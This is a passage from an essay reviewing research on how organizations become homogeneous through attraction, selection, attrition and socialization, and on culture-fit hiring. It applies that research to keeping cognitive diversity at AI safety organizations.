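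A public-health official would differ from machine-learning researchers in field of study and experience outside the industry, and perhaps in level of education. An effect of 4% can add up for someone who is unusual in several ways at once. Based on the study's coefficients, an executive one standard deviation more different than average in all three respects would have had about a 51% chance of leaving within three years, compared with 35% for the average executive. The equivalent annual rates are about 21% and 13%. The earlier example of an organization of 100 assumed 20% and 10%, which looks a little pessimistic but not far off.

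These rates come from bankers in the 1980s whose average age was 55, and the directories did not distinguish resignations from retirements or forced departures. The rates therefore can't be applied directly to young researchers at a charity.

High rank may offer some protection. Among executives below the top rank, being different explained 6% of the variance in who left. Among presidents, chief executives and chairmen, it explained 2%, which was not statistically significant. The gap between the two groups could also be due to chance.

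The banks filled an average of 43% of the vacancies on these teams from inside the firm. Teams that relied more on insiders ended up more alike in age, field of study, outside experience and military service. Jackson and colleagues found no sign that top executives preferred to promote people like themselves, but only 5% of the lower-ranking executives were promoted during the study, too few to rule out such a preference.

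### Attraction, selection or attrition

Comparing the effects of attraction, selection and attrition requires data on applicants, recruits and leavers. If applicants vary less than the working population, attraction has narrowed the range. A further drop in variation from applicants to recruits would point to selection, and a drop from recruits to long-term staff would point to attrition.

In *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018), In-Sue Oh and colleagues followed the personalities and careers of employees at three South Korean companies. The companies were in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals, according to the Fox School of Business's summary, *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* Employees became more alike over time, most of all in extraversion. Selection contributed most to this similarity within companies, while attraction contributed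 most to the growing differences between them, which were largest in neuroticism.

If this holds elsewhere, organizations lose more variety in hiring than through later departures. An employer who has already hired an unusual person is past the stage where these companies lost the most variety. However, three companies in one country are a small sample. Attrition also builds up year by year, while selection happens all at once, so attrition's share of the loss could be larger over a longer period.

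In *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025) followed a much broader group, but they studied occupations rather than employers. They used a representative German survey that recorded people's jobs every year and measured five personality traits in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. They calculated the personality distance between each pair of people, from 0 to 90, by adding up the differences between their answers to 15 questions.

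The test for selective attrition used people who had the same occupation at the start of a period. It compared the average distance between two people who stayed in that occupation with the average distance between one who stayed and one who left for another.

| Period | Both stayed | One stayed, one left |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 22.85 | 22.90 |
| 2009–2013 | 23.33 | 23.52 |
| 2013–2017 | 22.48 | 22.83 |
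| 2005–2017 | 22.68 | 22.90 |

Leavers were less like the stayers in every period, as Schneider's model predicts, but the gaps were tiny. The largest was 0.35 points, about a twentieth of the standard deviation of the distances between pairs (about 6.5).

All four gaps were statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In the first period, the test treated more than a million pairs as separate observations, even though they came from fewer than 11,000 people, each of whom appeared in many pairs. The gaps' consistent direction across three successive periods is more persuasive than the significance levels.

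Rossetti and colleagues found equally weak signs of the other processes. People with similar personalities tended to enter similar occupations, but personality mattered very little compared with gender. In the first period, two people's personalities would have had to be 47 points further apart for their occupations to differ as much as a man's and a woman's typically did.

People who stayed in similar occupations also grew more alike. Among pairs who began equally far apart, those in unrelated occupations were about 0.45 points further apart after four years than those in the same occupation. A little of the similarity within an occupation therefore develops without anyone leaving. The combined effect of all these processes is modest too. In 2005, two people in the same occupation were 22.83 points apart on average, compared with 23.43 for any two workers.

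The departures in this study are like quitting AI safety altogether, not like moving from one AI safety group to another. People who like the work but dislike their colleagues can change employers, and the German data would not count that as leaving. These figures could therefore understate attrition from single organizations.

### Weak and null results

Some researchers looked for the attraction-selection-attrition cycle and found little or no evidence of it. In the job-choice experiment by Bretz and colleagues, which had 211 students, the only difference between those who chose each company was in the need for achievement, and it was weak. The two groups scored 56 and 54 points on a scale with a standard deviation of about 9, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.076).

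Predictions based on all fourteen needs were right for 60% of the students' choices, compared with 55% for guessing that every student would pick the more popular company. The two groups were also equally varied. The students had seen only a five-minute interview about each company, and most had never held a full-time job, so they may not have known which company would suit them.

Bretz and Dreher (1990) tested attrition with much better data in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*. A multinational oil company hired 529 managers, professionals and technical staff between 1964 and 1966 and gave them all a personality test with ten scales. Over the next fifteen years, 355 of them left, most of them by choice. The 174 who stayed had much the same average scores as those who left early, in the middle or late. Their scores also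 varied just as much, which matters because a company that lost misfits at both ends of a scale would keep the same average while its staff grew more alike.

Bretz and Dreher calculated that they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect that explained just 1% of the variance. That estimate was too high because they based it on overlapping groups, which counted the people who stayed longest four times. With the four separate groups, the chance is a little under half, and it rises above 80% only for effects that explain at least about 2% of the variance. The study is good evidence against a strong effect of personality on who left, but it could easily have missed an effect as small as the German one.

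The oil company also gave the test to people who had already joined, some nearly two years earlier. Anyone who left before taking it is missing from the data. If misfits leave mostly in the first few months, as Schneider's account of early turnover suggests, some of them had left before the study began.

*The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) compared the Myers-Briggs scores of 87 women who managed shops for a book retailer, grouped by whether they had been with the company for less than eighteen months, eighteen months to five years, or longer. On three of the four scales, scores varied less among the longer-serving managers. On judging–perceiving, for example, the standard deviation fell from about 30 in the newest group to 21 in the most experienced. On the fourth scale, extraversion, it rose from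 22 to 28. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Denton then compared 15 sales districts. Where managers had served longer on average, they were more alike in judging–perceiving (a correlation of −0.61 between average service and variance) but more varied in extraversion (+0.63), and both correlations were significant. Denton's abstract mentions only the support for Schneider, while the European replication mentions only the result for extraversion, so the two give opposite impressions. Neither correlation deserves much weight, because each district had about five managers and one unusual person can greatly change the spread in a group that small.

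Denton suggested that people can run a bookshop well whether they are outgoing or reserved, so nothing pushes either kind out. The other studies differ on which traits people are sorted by. The Korean companies grew most uniform on extraversion, but it was one of the two traits on which European managers were least alike. If the cycle always worked on the same traits, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

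The earlier studies Denton reviewed also had mixed results. One found that organizations differed in personality, but that senior people were no closer to their organization's typical profile than their junior colleagues were. In another, people who differed from their coworkers in conscientiousness had been with the organization longer, contrary to what Schneider's model suggests.

### When the organization changes

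These studies treat the organization as fixed and examine which people fit it. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) instead examines what happens when the organization changes. It uses yearly turnover figures for 1991 to 1995 from more than 100 young technology firms in Silicon Valley, typically about six years old.

The researchers asked founders what kind of organization they had originally envisioned, and asked current chief executives a similar question. They used the answers to classify each firm by what tied employees to it (affection for the company, interesting work or money), how it coordinated them, and whether it chose them for skills, long-term potential or cultural fit. Most firms fell into five of the 36 possible combinations. In the "commitment" model, for example, founders hired for cultural fit and hoped for a family-like bond, while in the "star" model they hired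 elite people for their potential and gave them a lot of autonomy.

Turnover rose when firms moved away from their founders' model, and the firms' later performance suffered as a result. The turnover seemed to be concentrated among the most senior employees, which Baron and colleagues attributed to disenchantment among the old guard. However, firms do not change their model at random, and a firm in trouble may both change how it works and lose experienced people.

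If Baron and colleagues are right, people can become misfits without changing, because the organization changes around them. An AI safety organization that reorganizes to make room for people who think differently may therefore lose some of those who joined for the way it used to work. That would still be selective attrition, but of the original type of employee rather than the newcomers. An organization can therefore replace one kind of uniformity with another while its turnover figures make it look diverse.

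### Personality, background and belief

None of these researchers measured what people believed about the problems they worked on or how they reasoned about those problems. The nearest substitutes are the sensing–intuition and thinking–feeling scales, which cover how people take in information and reach judgements. In the European study, employers made the most difference on these scales, and the most organizations showed agreement on them. Jackson and colleagues linked field of study to cognitive style, and differences in field of study were among those that predicted leaving a bank. These findings hint that organizations may sort people more by how they think than by how outgoing they are. But the questionnaire records how people describe their own preferences, and two people who both prefer logic can reason from different assumptions.

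Denton's explanation for extraversion is a reason to expect stronger sorting on beliefs. A researcher's sociability may make little difference to the work, while her views about which risks are serious affect which projects she proposes and how she judges other people's. Interviewers at a mission-driven organization may also ask candidates directly what they believe about the mission, which makes beliefs easy to select on. But an employer that deliberately hires people with unusual beliefs may protect them, as no bank did for executives with unusual degrees.

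Similarity in personality can also help. In a study of 47 military teams described in the European paper, teams whose members varied less in agreeableness tended to get better performance ratings, as did teams with higher average agreeableness and conscientiousness. An AI safety organization could reasonably want staff who are all conscientious but disagree about almost everything, and those staff would count as homogeneous in a personality study.

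People may also respond more to the differences they perceive than to actual ones. In two field studies, *Perceived deep-level dissimilarity* found that feeling different from coworkers in underlying ways affected outcomes including job attitudes, helping, withdrawal from work and turnover, beyond the effects of actual differences. This feeling depended partly on people's extraversion and agreeableness. Two hires with the same unusual views might therefore have quite different chances of staying, depending on how different each of them felt.

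The main difficulty in applying these findings to cognitive diversity is that adults' personalities are fairly stable, whereas their beliefs can change within a month and people can hide them. The German workers' personalities converged by less than half a point in four years, so people whose personalities do not suit a workplace mostly have to put up with it or leave. The directories that Jackson and colleagues used would still have listed an executive's unusual degree years after he had come to think like the rest of the team.

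## How newcomers change after they join

To find out whether newcomers come to think like their colleagues, researchers have to measure the same people when they arrive and again later. A few have done this with newcomers' values and the language in their emails, but hardly anyone has with their beliefs.

### What newcomers learn, and from whom

When the public-health official starts work, she mostly has to learn practical things, such as what her job involves, who decides what gets published, and what her colleagues mean by words like "evaluation" (a test of what an AI model can or will do). Learning the job also changes some of her beliefs, for instance when a colleague shows her that a safeguard she had trusted fails within an afternoon of testing.

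The official also wants her colleagues to accept her. According to earlier research summarized in *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018), newcomers tend to be anxious and unsure of themselves, and their colleagues watch them most closely in the early months, so they have a strong incentive to conform. She may drop a question simply because she has already asked it twice. People can often win acceptance just by keeping quiet, without the change in beliefs that learning tends to bring.

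Newcomers also copy the people others respect. The official might structure her memos the way a senior researcher does and skip the objections he doesn't bother to answer. Copying is a quick way to learn, but because she can't yet tell his skills from his assumptions, she will pick up both.

Rewards can also change what newcomers work on. If managers listen politely to a newcomer's proposal on disease-style surveillance but give her proposal on model evaluations two staff and a budget, her next proposal will probably be about evaluations. After a few years, evaluations are what she knows best, though she may never have decided that they matter more.

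March's simulation used a single socialization rate, but people differ in how readily they adjust. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a summary from an American center that studies the child-welfare workforce, links adjustment to traits such as extraversion and to habits such as seeking information and building relationships.

### Training people to conform or to innovate

Organizations also influence how much newcomers change. In *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (working paper 1977, final version 1979), Van Maanen and Schein argued that the way an organization brings people in affects whether they do the job as they found it or try to change it. They described six choices organizations make about how to bring people in.

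| Choice | Example of the first | Example of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Ten recruits take a course together | One recruit learns alone |
| Formal or informal | Recruits train apart from the work | Recruits learn on the job |
| Sequential or random | Training follows a set order | Nobody sets an order |
| Fixed or variable | Probation ends after six months | Probation ends when a manager decides |
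| Serial or disjunctive | A veteran in the same role trains the recruit | The post is new and has no predecessor |
| Investiture or divestiture | Managers welcome the recruit's existing habits | Managers try to strip those habits away |

Van Maanen and Schein expected newcomers to conform most when their training was sequential, variable, serial and based on divestiture. An AI safety organization would train the official this way if it gave her a reading list in a fixed order (sequential), didn't tell her when her probation would end (variable), had a veteran teach her the role (serial), and told her to forget how the health department did things (divestiture). Leaving the end of probation open would encourage conformity because people who don't know when they will be accepted are unlikely to risk an argument.

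They expected people to rethink their roles when training was individual, informal, random, disjunctive and based on investiture. For example, the same organization could create a new post for the official, let her find her own way around, and tell her it hired her for her public-health habits.

Later researchers grouped the tactics a little differently and called the first option in each row "institutionalized" and the second "individualized". Ashforth and Saks (1996), in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business-school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those who reported more institutionalized training were less stressed, more committed and less inclined to quit. They also attempted and made fewer changes to how their jobs were done.

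A structured program that retains more newcomers but also makes them more likely to conform may not help an employer preserve different ways of thinking. Suppose such a program in the organization of 100 halved the minority's yearly exit rate from 20% to 10% but raised its conversion rate from 15% to 25%. The proportion of minority members who stay and keep their approach would be 0.90 × 0.75, or 67.5% a year, compared with 68% before. The organization would retain many more of them but have slightly fewer people who think differently.

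These numbers are invented, and the survey does not prove that training caused the differences. Graduates who already liked their employer may have described its training as more orderly. The later grouping also counts investiture as institutionalized, but Van Maanen and Schein expected it to encourage innovation. Investiture is probably the tactic that matters most to someone hired for her differences. An onboarding experiment at the Indian outsourcing company Wipro directly tested something close to it.

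### Auditors and their firms' values

Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, followed 171 entry-level auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms and measured how closely each recruit's values matched the firm's, both at entry and later. She had developed a tool for this, the Organizational Culture Profile, with Charles O'Reilly and David Caldwell. An employee sorts value statements by how much they matter to her, people who know the firm sort the same statements by how well they describe it, and the correlation between the two rankings measures the employee's fit.

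Recruits whose values matched the firm's at entry adjusted faster. They were also more satisfied and more inclined to stay, and they stayed longer, as Schneider would predict. But recruits who went through the most vigorous socialization ended up closer to the firm's values than other recruits. Selection, attrition and socialization therefore all operated in the same firms, although Chatman claimed only "some support" for each hypothesis.

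The socialization result could also have arisen because recruits who were already warming to the firm took more part in its training and social life. There is also contrary evidence from the same profession. *Selection-socialization control in auditing firms*, a University of Arizona dissertation, found no sign that people who had been with an auditing firm longer perceived its values more similarly. Years of service are a crude measure of socialization, since one firm may train people intensively for six months and another may barely train them. Still, if simply working at a firm made people more alike, we would expect length of service to have some effect.

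### Ten million emails

Questionnaires are too infrequent to show how someone changes from month to month, so Srivastava and colleagues used email instead. They obtained every internal message that full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology company exchanged between 2009 and 2014, except those involving the company's lawyers. They had 10.24 million messages from 601 people, and personnel records showing who had quit and who had been dismissed.

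They sorted the words in each message into 64 categories, such as swear words, negations, "I" words and words about family, using a standard dictionary called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). For each employee and month, they then compared the mix of categories in the messages the person sent with the mix in the messages the person received. If O is the outgoing mix, I is the incoming mix and M is the average of the two, then

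fit = −log[½ KL(O‖M) + ½ KL(I‖M)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one mix is from another. KL(O‖M) is the sum, over all categories, of each category's share in O times log₂(O/M) for that category. The quantity in square brackets is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common, so a higher fit score means someone writes more like her correspondents.

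Suppose there were only two categories, "I" words and "we" words, and the official's incoming mail contained equal amounts of each. If 80% of her own words were "I" words in her first month, the bracketed quantity would be 0.073 and her fit 2.6. If that share fell to 60% by the summer, the bracketed quantity would be 0.0073 and her fit 4.9.

The average newcomer's cultural fit started about 0.3 standard deviations below the company average and reached it by the end of the first year. It kept rising after that, but more slowly. Newcomers' initial fit varied widely, even though the company strongly emphasized hiring for it.

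Employees who wrote like their coworkers were more likely to become managers and less likely to be dismissed. Srivastava and colleagues estimated that an employee with high linguistic fit (the 95th percentile) had a 48% chance of becoming a manager within three years, compared with about 32% at median fit and 18% at low fit (the 5th percentile). An employee with low fit had a 46% chance of being dismissed within three years, four times the chance at median fit.

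The researchers paired each person who left with someone who had joined in the same month and stayed. At the start, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. The fit of those who stayed then rose steadily. Among those who were later dismissed, fit stayed low for the first third of their time at the company and then fell further. Among those who later quit, fit kept pace with that of the stayers at first, peaked about halfway through their time there, and then declined.

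How quickly people adapted in the first six months mattered at least as much as where they began. Newcomers who started with low fit but adapted fast had a lower risk of dismissal than those who started with high fit and adapted slowly. The paper says that a gain of a third of a standard deviation per month, faster than about 90% of newcomers managed, cut the risk of dismissal by 30%. Its own hazard ratio implies a larger cut, of about 56%. (The ratio is 0.086 for a gain of one full standard deviation per month, and the cube root of 0.086 is 0.44.)

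Srivastava and colleagues concluded that early adaptation protects people against dismissal but does not affect whether they quit. The claim about quitting is less secure. By the same calculation, fast adapters had about a third less risk of quitting, but with only 56 resignations in the analysis, the result was not statistically significant. A separate check on only the people who left did suggest that early adaptation matters more for dismissal than for quitting.

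The analysis included 68 dismissals, so more than half of these departures were not the employee's choice. In Schneider's model, people who don't fit mostly choose to leave. But this company dismissed many of the people who never came to write like their colleagues, though some of them may have been bad at the job.

### Drifting away before quitting

The people who quit had adapted earlier, so inability does not explain their later decline. Srivastava and colleagues argued that keeping up with a culture takes continual effort, which people stop making when they no longer feel attached to the organization. They ruled out a change in the whole company's language as the cause, but they could not observe anyone's motives. Someone who has already accepted another job may stop trying to match her colleagues' tone. A person's score may also drop if she moves to a project where people write differently,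 since the measure compares her with whoever is emailing her that month.

The decline is also easy to misread as a warning sign that someone will quit. The researchers looked back at the email of people who had quit, so we cannot tell from their work how many people with declining fit go on to quit. In *The New Analytics of Culture*, a later summary for managers, Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava (2020) strongly advised against using such measures to select, reward or punish individual employees.

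If the official quit after two years and followed the typical path, her writing would have been most like her colleagues' at around twelve months. A manager who checked on her then would have thought she was settling in well. Some of that early conformity may have been shallow, because someone who had really come to share her colleagues' views would have had less reason to start writing differently from them again.

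According to older research cited by Srivastava and colleagues, putting on a front at work is draining, and people often end the strain by bringing their real thoughts and feelings into line with it or by leaving. Members who stay silent about their differences may therefore later change their views or leave. If so, counting silent members at one moment would understate how much cognitive diversity an organization is about to lose.

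### Reading a culture and believing in it

Some of the same researchers later surveyed the company's employees. *Deciphering the Cultural Code* (Lu, Chatman and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of congruence that earlier work on fit had tended to treat as one. Value congruence is how closely an employee's values match her colleagues'. Perceptual congruence is how accurately she can report what her colleagues value, whether or not she agrees with them.

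Employees who read the culture accurately wrote more like their colleagues. Sharing the culture's values did not have that effect, but it did predict who stayed. The published version, *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, attributes this difference to the situations people are in. People rely on their sense of what others expect in everyday exchanges, but their own values matter when they occasionally step back and ask whether they belong there. Corritore and colleagues added that employees who read the culture accurately performed better at work but were no more likely to stay, and that those who shared its values performed no better.

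An employee can conform without agreeing. A former civil servant who is good at reading people will soon learn that her colleagues like explicit probabilities and dislike appeals to public opinion, and she will write accordingly. Her emails would look the same if she had been persuaded, so an observer could mistake her conformity for agreement. An observer could also make the opposite mistake, because someone who now agrees with her colleagues on every point may go on writing like a civil servant for years.

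Lu and colleagues also estimated how much coworkers influence one another, using a reorganization at the company that changed whom people dealt with for reasons largely outside their control. What employees saw others do affected their behavior and their reading of the culture, but had less effect on their values. This is in some tension with Chatman's finding that vigorous socialization brought auditors closer to their firms' values. An intensive introduction to a first professional job may change people more than having new people to correspond with.

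Neither result applies directly to the official's beliefs about AI. The survey covered what makes a workplace desirable, and people may hold a preference for something like teamwork more firmly than an estimate of when a dangerous system will arrive. Her colleagues will give her plenty of evidence and arguments that could change such an estimate.

### Shared vocabulary, different reasoning

In their email study, Srivastava and colleagues deliberately measured style rather than subject matter, so that two people working on the same problem would not score as similar just because they used the same technical terms. Swearing made the largest contribution to differences in fit, followed by words about religion and family. The measure would treat "We should fund the monitoring team first" and "We should fund the policy team first" as nearly the same sentence, although they could come from opposite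 sides of the organization's most important argument. The results therefore do not show that newcomers lose whatever made them different within about a year.

Adopting the common language may even make a newcomer's different perspective more useful. Corritore and colleagues noted that people with unusual perspectives often struggle to get coworkers to take their ideas seriously. Once the official can state her objection in terms of threat models (accounts of how a particular harm would come about), her coworkers can at least understand it.

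The new vocabulary may also change her reasoning without anyone arguing for the change. People in AI safety call accidents that alert the world before a catastrophe "warning shots". If the official starts calling the injuries she used to count warning shots, she is already treating them as signs of something worse, when her original point was that they mattered in themselves.

How much people need to fit in seems to depend on whom they are connected to at work. In another analysis of email and careers, summarized by Corritore and colleagues, fitting in was especially valuable for employees who connected otherwise separate groups, and those who tried to do this without fitting in did particularly badly. However, misfits with close ties inside a single group benefited from being different, apparently because colleagues who trusted them tolerated the difference. This finding favors small groups,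 as does the simulation by Fang and colleagues, though the misfits at this company seem to have needed close ties more than separation from other groups.

Researchers can measure reasoning more directly than by counting pronouns and swear words. Goldberg, Srivastava and two colleagues at Stanford analyzed messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, from 117 remote software teams. They looked for moments when people discussing the same topic meant different things by it. These differences made teams less likely to meet their milestones when they were defining a problem or nearing the end of a project, but more likely in the middle, when they needed ideas. A team that sounds unanimous the week before a deadline may just be trying to finish, so measuring then can make its members look more alike than they are.

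A newcomer can also learn the organization's way of thinking while keeping her own. Corritore and colleagues used anonymous employee reviews of nearly 500 public companies on Glassdoor to distinguish disagreement between employees from variety within each employee's ideas. Companies whose employees disagreed with one another about the culture earned a lower return on their assets. Market valuations were higher, and patents more numerous and better, at companies where individual employees each described the culture in terms of many different ideas. The reviews were about workplace culture, and successful companies may attract people with broader ideas. But if something similar holds for ways of reasoning, an official who learns to argue like her colleagues and can still think like an epidemiologist is more valuable than when she joined, even though she now resembles them more.

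To tell addition from replacement, researchers would have to ask people what they believe about the substance of their work before they join and again a few years later. Such studies are scarce, and nothing from 2025 or 2026 seems to fill the gap, so the 15% conversion rate assumed for the organization of 100 is still a guess. The yearly rate may also not be constant, since email style changed fastest in the first few months. If beliefs change on the same schedule, an employer who first asked the official for her views at her one-year review would have missed most of the change.

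## Hiring for culture fit and for culture add

Newcomers who think differently may change their minds or fall silent, but many people who think differently are never hired. At the three Korean companies that Oh and colleagues followed, selection did more than attraction or attrition to make employees alike. Interviewers who reject a capable candidate often say that she isn't a good fit, which can mean several things.

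### What interviewers mean by fit

When interviewers talk about culture fit, they sometimes mean shared purpose. An interviewer at an AI safety organization may doubt that a public-health official cares enough about severe risks from AI to stay if offered a better-paid job. Sometimes they mean compatible working norms, such as whether she puts her reasoning in writing, takes blunt criticism of a draft, and warns people early when she will miss a deadline. Sometimes they mean social familiarity, and the interviewer may object that she went to a different sort of university, doesn't get the jokes, and was hard to talk to at lunch.

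A mission-driven organization has good reason to insist on shared purpose, and AI safety organizations screen for it. Working norms matter more in some jobs than in others, and a manager can teach many of them. Social familiarity usually grows within a few months of working together, and it is weak evidence of whether someone can do the job. But an interviewer can write "poor fit" when any of the three is missing, and a candidate from outside the field will probably score lower on familiarity regardless of her purpose and working habits.

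*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) distinguishes "supplementary fit", where a person is similar to her surroundings, from "complementary fit", where one supplies what the other lacks. In complementary fit, the employee may fill a gap in the organization, for example by bringing a skill that her coworkers lack (QIC-WD's example), or the organization may meet a need of hers, such as interesting work or a secure contract.

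Hiring for culture add means looking for supplementary fit on core commitments and complementary fit on knowledge or approach. The official would share her colleagues' aim of preventing mass deaths and would bring experience of real outbreaks, which none of them has. Most interviewers use "culture fit" to mean similarity in knowledge or approach as well as in core commitments.

### Satisfaction, commitment and performance

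The case for hiring people who fit is strong, at least if the aim is a contented staff. In 1991, O'Reilly, Chatman and Caldwell measured fit with their value-sorting exercise, the Organizational Culture Profile. They found that employees whose values matched their organization's were more satisfied and more committed a year later, and less likely to have left after two years.

Kristof-Brown and colleagues statistically pooled the results of 172 studies of fit in a meta-analysis. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and corrected most of them for measurement error.

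| Outcome | Fit with the organization | Fit with the job |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Commitment to the organization | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Intention to quit | −0.35 | −0.46 |
| Actual turnover | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Overall performance | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Employees who fit their organization well tend to be much more committed to it but perform only slightly better. Based on squared correlations, fit accounts for about 26% of the variance in commitment, 2% of the variance in who leaves, and 0.5% of the variance in performance.

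Even the figures for attitudes are probably too high. In many of these studies, the same employee rated both her fit and her satisfaction, and someone in a good mood will rate both generously. When researchers instead measured fit by comparing the employee's own characteristics with other people's reports of the organization, fit correlated 0.29 with satisfaction and 0.27 with commitment.

The results also depend on what people have in common. Satisfaction correlated at 0.51 with similarity in values and 0.31 with similarity in goals, but only 0.08 with similarity in personality. The figure for goals, the closest measure here to mission alignment, comes almost entirely from one study of 13,388 schoolteachers. The weak correlation for personality gives an employer who wants satisfied staff little reason to look for people with the same temperament.

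Other reviewers found a somewhat stronger link between fit and performance. *The use of person-organization fit in employment decision making* (2006) estimates the correlation at 0.15, and *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes* describes the links with performance, helpfulness and turnover as weak to moderate. A correlation of 0.15 would mean that fit explains only about 2% of the variation in performance. The 2006 review also notes that an employer who uses fit to choose staff is using an employment test, which has to meet the same scientific and legal standards as any other.

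### Why a shared mission saves money

Economists have a separate argument for matching people to a mission. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer who cannot observe how hard an employee works and so pays a bonus if the project succeeds. In the model, some employees also care about success for its own sake, and care more when they share the employer's mission.

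Let π be what success is worth to the employer and θ what it is worth to the employee, apart from any bonus. The employee's effort, which equals the chance of success, is the bonus plus θ. If she has no attractive offer elsewhere and π is larger than θ, the employer does best by setting

bonus = (π − θ)/2, which produces effort of (π + θ)/2.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer, and let θ be what it is worth to the employee. If the employee shares the mission and θ is 0.3, the best bonus for the employer to offer is 0.15, and the project has a 45% chance of success. If she would prefer a different mission and θ is only 0.1, the best bonus rises to 0.25 and the chance of success falls to 35%. The employee who shares the mission therefore works harder for a smaller bonus. Good outside offers push her bonus up, but the employer can still pay her exactly θ less than it would pay someone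 who didn't care about success.

This is useful to a charity that competes with AI companies for staff. But Besley and Ghatak define a mission broadly, to include how an organization does its work as well as what it is for. By this definition, two doctors who both want to save lives but disagree about treatment have different missions. So would the official and her colleagues, if she wanted to start from injury reports and they from an argument about future systems. An employer who took the model literally would screen for agreement on method. Nobody in the model can be mistaken about the mission, so disagreement has drawbacks and no benefits.

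Besley and Ghatak identify one serious drawback of matching, which is resistance to change. Suppose the employer finds a new approach that would raise the value of success, π, from 0.6 to 0.7, but the staff joined for the old approach, so the change would cut θ from 0.3 to 0.15. The sum of π and θ would fall from 0.90 to 0.85, and the employer's expected gain would fall with it, so she would keep the old approach even though she knows the new one is better. Schneider feared the same outcome, but he thought it would happen because nobody inside would notice the need for change.

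### Lower turnover and the loss of misfits

People who fit an organization leave less often than people who don't, which is Schneider's selective attrition. Employers usually count this lower turnover as a benefit of hiring for fit. Kristof-Brown and colleagues used Schneider's model to explain their turnover result. Employers have to hire for ability, so they take on some people who don't suit the organization, and those people leave over time.

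If 10% of all staff leave during a year, a correlation of −0.14 roughly implies that someone one standard deviation below average in fit has about a 14% chance of leaving. The 2006 review estimates a stronger link, 0.24, which would raise that chance to about 17%. In the hypothetical organization of 100, each member of the minority had a 20% chance of leaving in a year. A person would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations below average in fit to have that chance on the higher estimate, and about 2.4 on the lower one. The official may well be that far below average, but most people an interviewer would call a poor fit are not.

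Another of Kristof-Brown and colleagues' results is a problem for Schneider's theory. If misfits kept leaving or being persuaded, long-serving employees should fit better than recent ones. Across 28 sets of results covering about 6,000 people, the correlation between fit with the organization and length of service was 0.03, or almost zero. Perhaps people and organizations drift apart about as fast as attrition and persuasion improve fit. Or the process may be weak in most workplaces, as the German and oil-company data also suggest.

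### How elite firms judged fit

All this concerns how well people fit, or feel they fit, once they are in the job. Interviewers have to guess at fit beforehand, and they guess poorly. In the studies that Kristof-Brown and colleagues combined, job offers had a correlation of 0.50 with the fit that interviewers perceived, but only 0.03 with the fit that researchers calculated from separate measures of the candidate and the organization.

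For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for top American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms between 2006 and 2008, 40 in each industry. She asked what they looked for in candidates and had many of them evaluate invented résumés aloud. She also spent nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern at one firm, where she could not sit in on job interviews but questioned interviewers afterwards and watched the committee choose candidates.

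Of the 120 evaluators, 72 ranked fit as their most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical ability and polish with clients. They mostly used "fit" to mean how people spent their free time. About four-fifths used some version of an airport test, asking whether they would enjoy being stranded overnight with the candidate. Blake, one of the invented applicants, played lacrosse and squash. A hiring manager at a self-consciously "scrappy" law firm rejected him for playing these sports, although he had good enough grades and relevant experience. A manager at an old-fashioned investment bank picked him for the same reason.

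Such judgements may do more harm because many evaluators read similarity as merit, not as a matter of taste. The head of recruiting at one bank told Rivera, "You are basically hiring yourself." A consultant who had been a college athlete ranked the two athletes first and second and declined to interview applicants with higher grades, more prestigious degrees and relevant work experience. He explained that he knew what serious sport demanded but was less sure about running a student newspaper. A banker admitted that he skipped the numerical questions when he was getting on well with a candidate, because he didn't want to watch the candidate flounder. Skipping them left him with no evidence against his first impression.

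Evaluators also preferred people who reasoned as they did. One consulting director said that interviewers who were quick at arithmetic wanted candidates with the same skill, while intuitive interviewers like herself wanted intuitive candidates, even though she thought the firm needed both. This is only one person's account, but it bears more directly on cognitive diversity than most studies of similarity at work do.

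Rivera concluded that these firms wanted demographic variety among applicants and cultural sameness among the people they hired. At the firm where she worked, women and ethnic minorities received offers at higher rates than men and white applicants did, so measuring demographic variety would not have revealed the preference for cultural sameness.

Rivera argued that fit did more than break ties among able applicants, because those on the shortlist still differed in class rank, coursework and experience, and the firms chose not to look harder at those differences. The firms said that people who fit would stay longer. Most of their recruits left within four years, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether they would have left even sooner if the firms had hired differently. Rivera studied how evaluators judged applicants and did not follow the recruits into their jobs. She said that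 the effect on performance was outside her study, so the people hired for fit may still have done their jobs well.

One banker's story is more encouraging for unusual candidates. He was soft-spoken and felt out of place at his firm, where he said many people wanted a preppy "frat boy". He had only ever fought for one applicant, a shy man who he thought lacked the usual confidence but badly wanted to succeed. That applicant got the job. An organization with even one person from public health on its interview panel might treat the official differently.

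### Culture add in practice

Recruiters and managers, largely at technology companies, began using the phrase "culture add" in the 2010s because they worried that "culture fit" had become a respectable way to reject people unlike themselves. Interviewers who hire for culture add typically ask what a candidate would bring that the team lacks, or when she last changed a team's mind.

These questions have a weakness, since a candidate can't know what an organization lacks until she has worked there. They also reward people who are good at describing themselves as different. The interviewer, too, has to recognize the contribution when he hears it. Rivera's athlete could see the value of sport because he had played it. An interviewer who has never worked on an outbreak may think the official's questions about reporting delays are a distraction. He may instead warm to a machine-learning researcher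 whose unusual hobby makes her sound original, and he would then be hiring for fit while calling it culture add.

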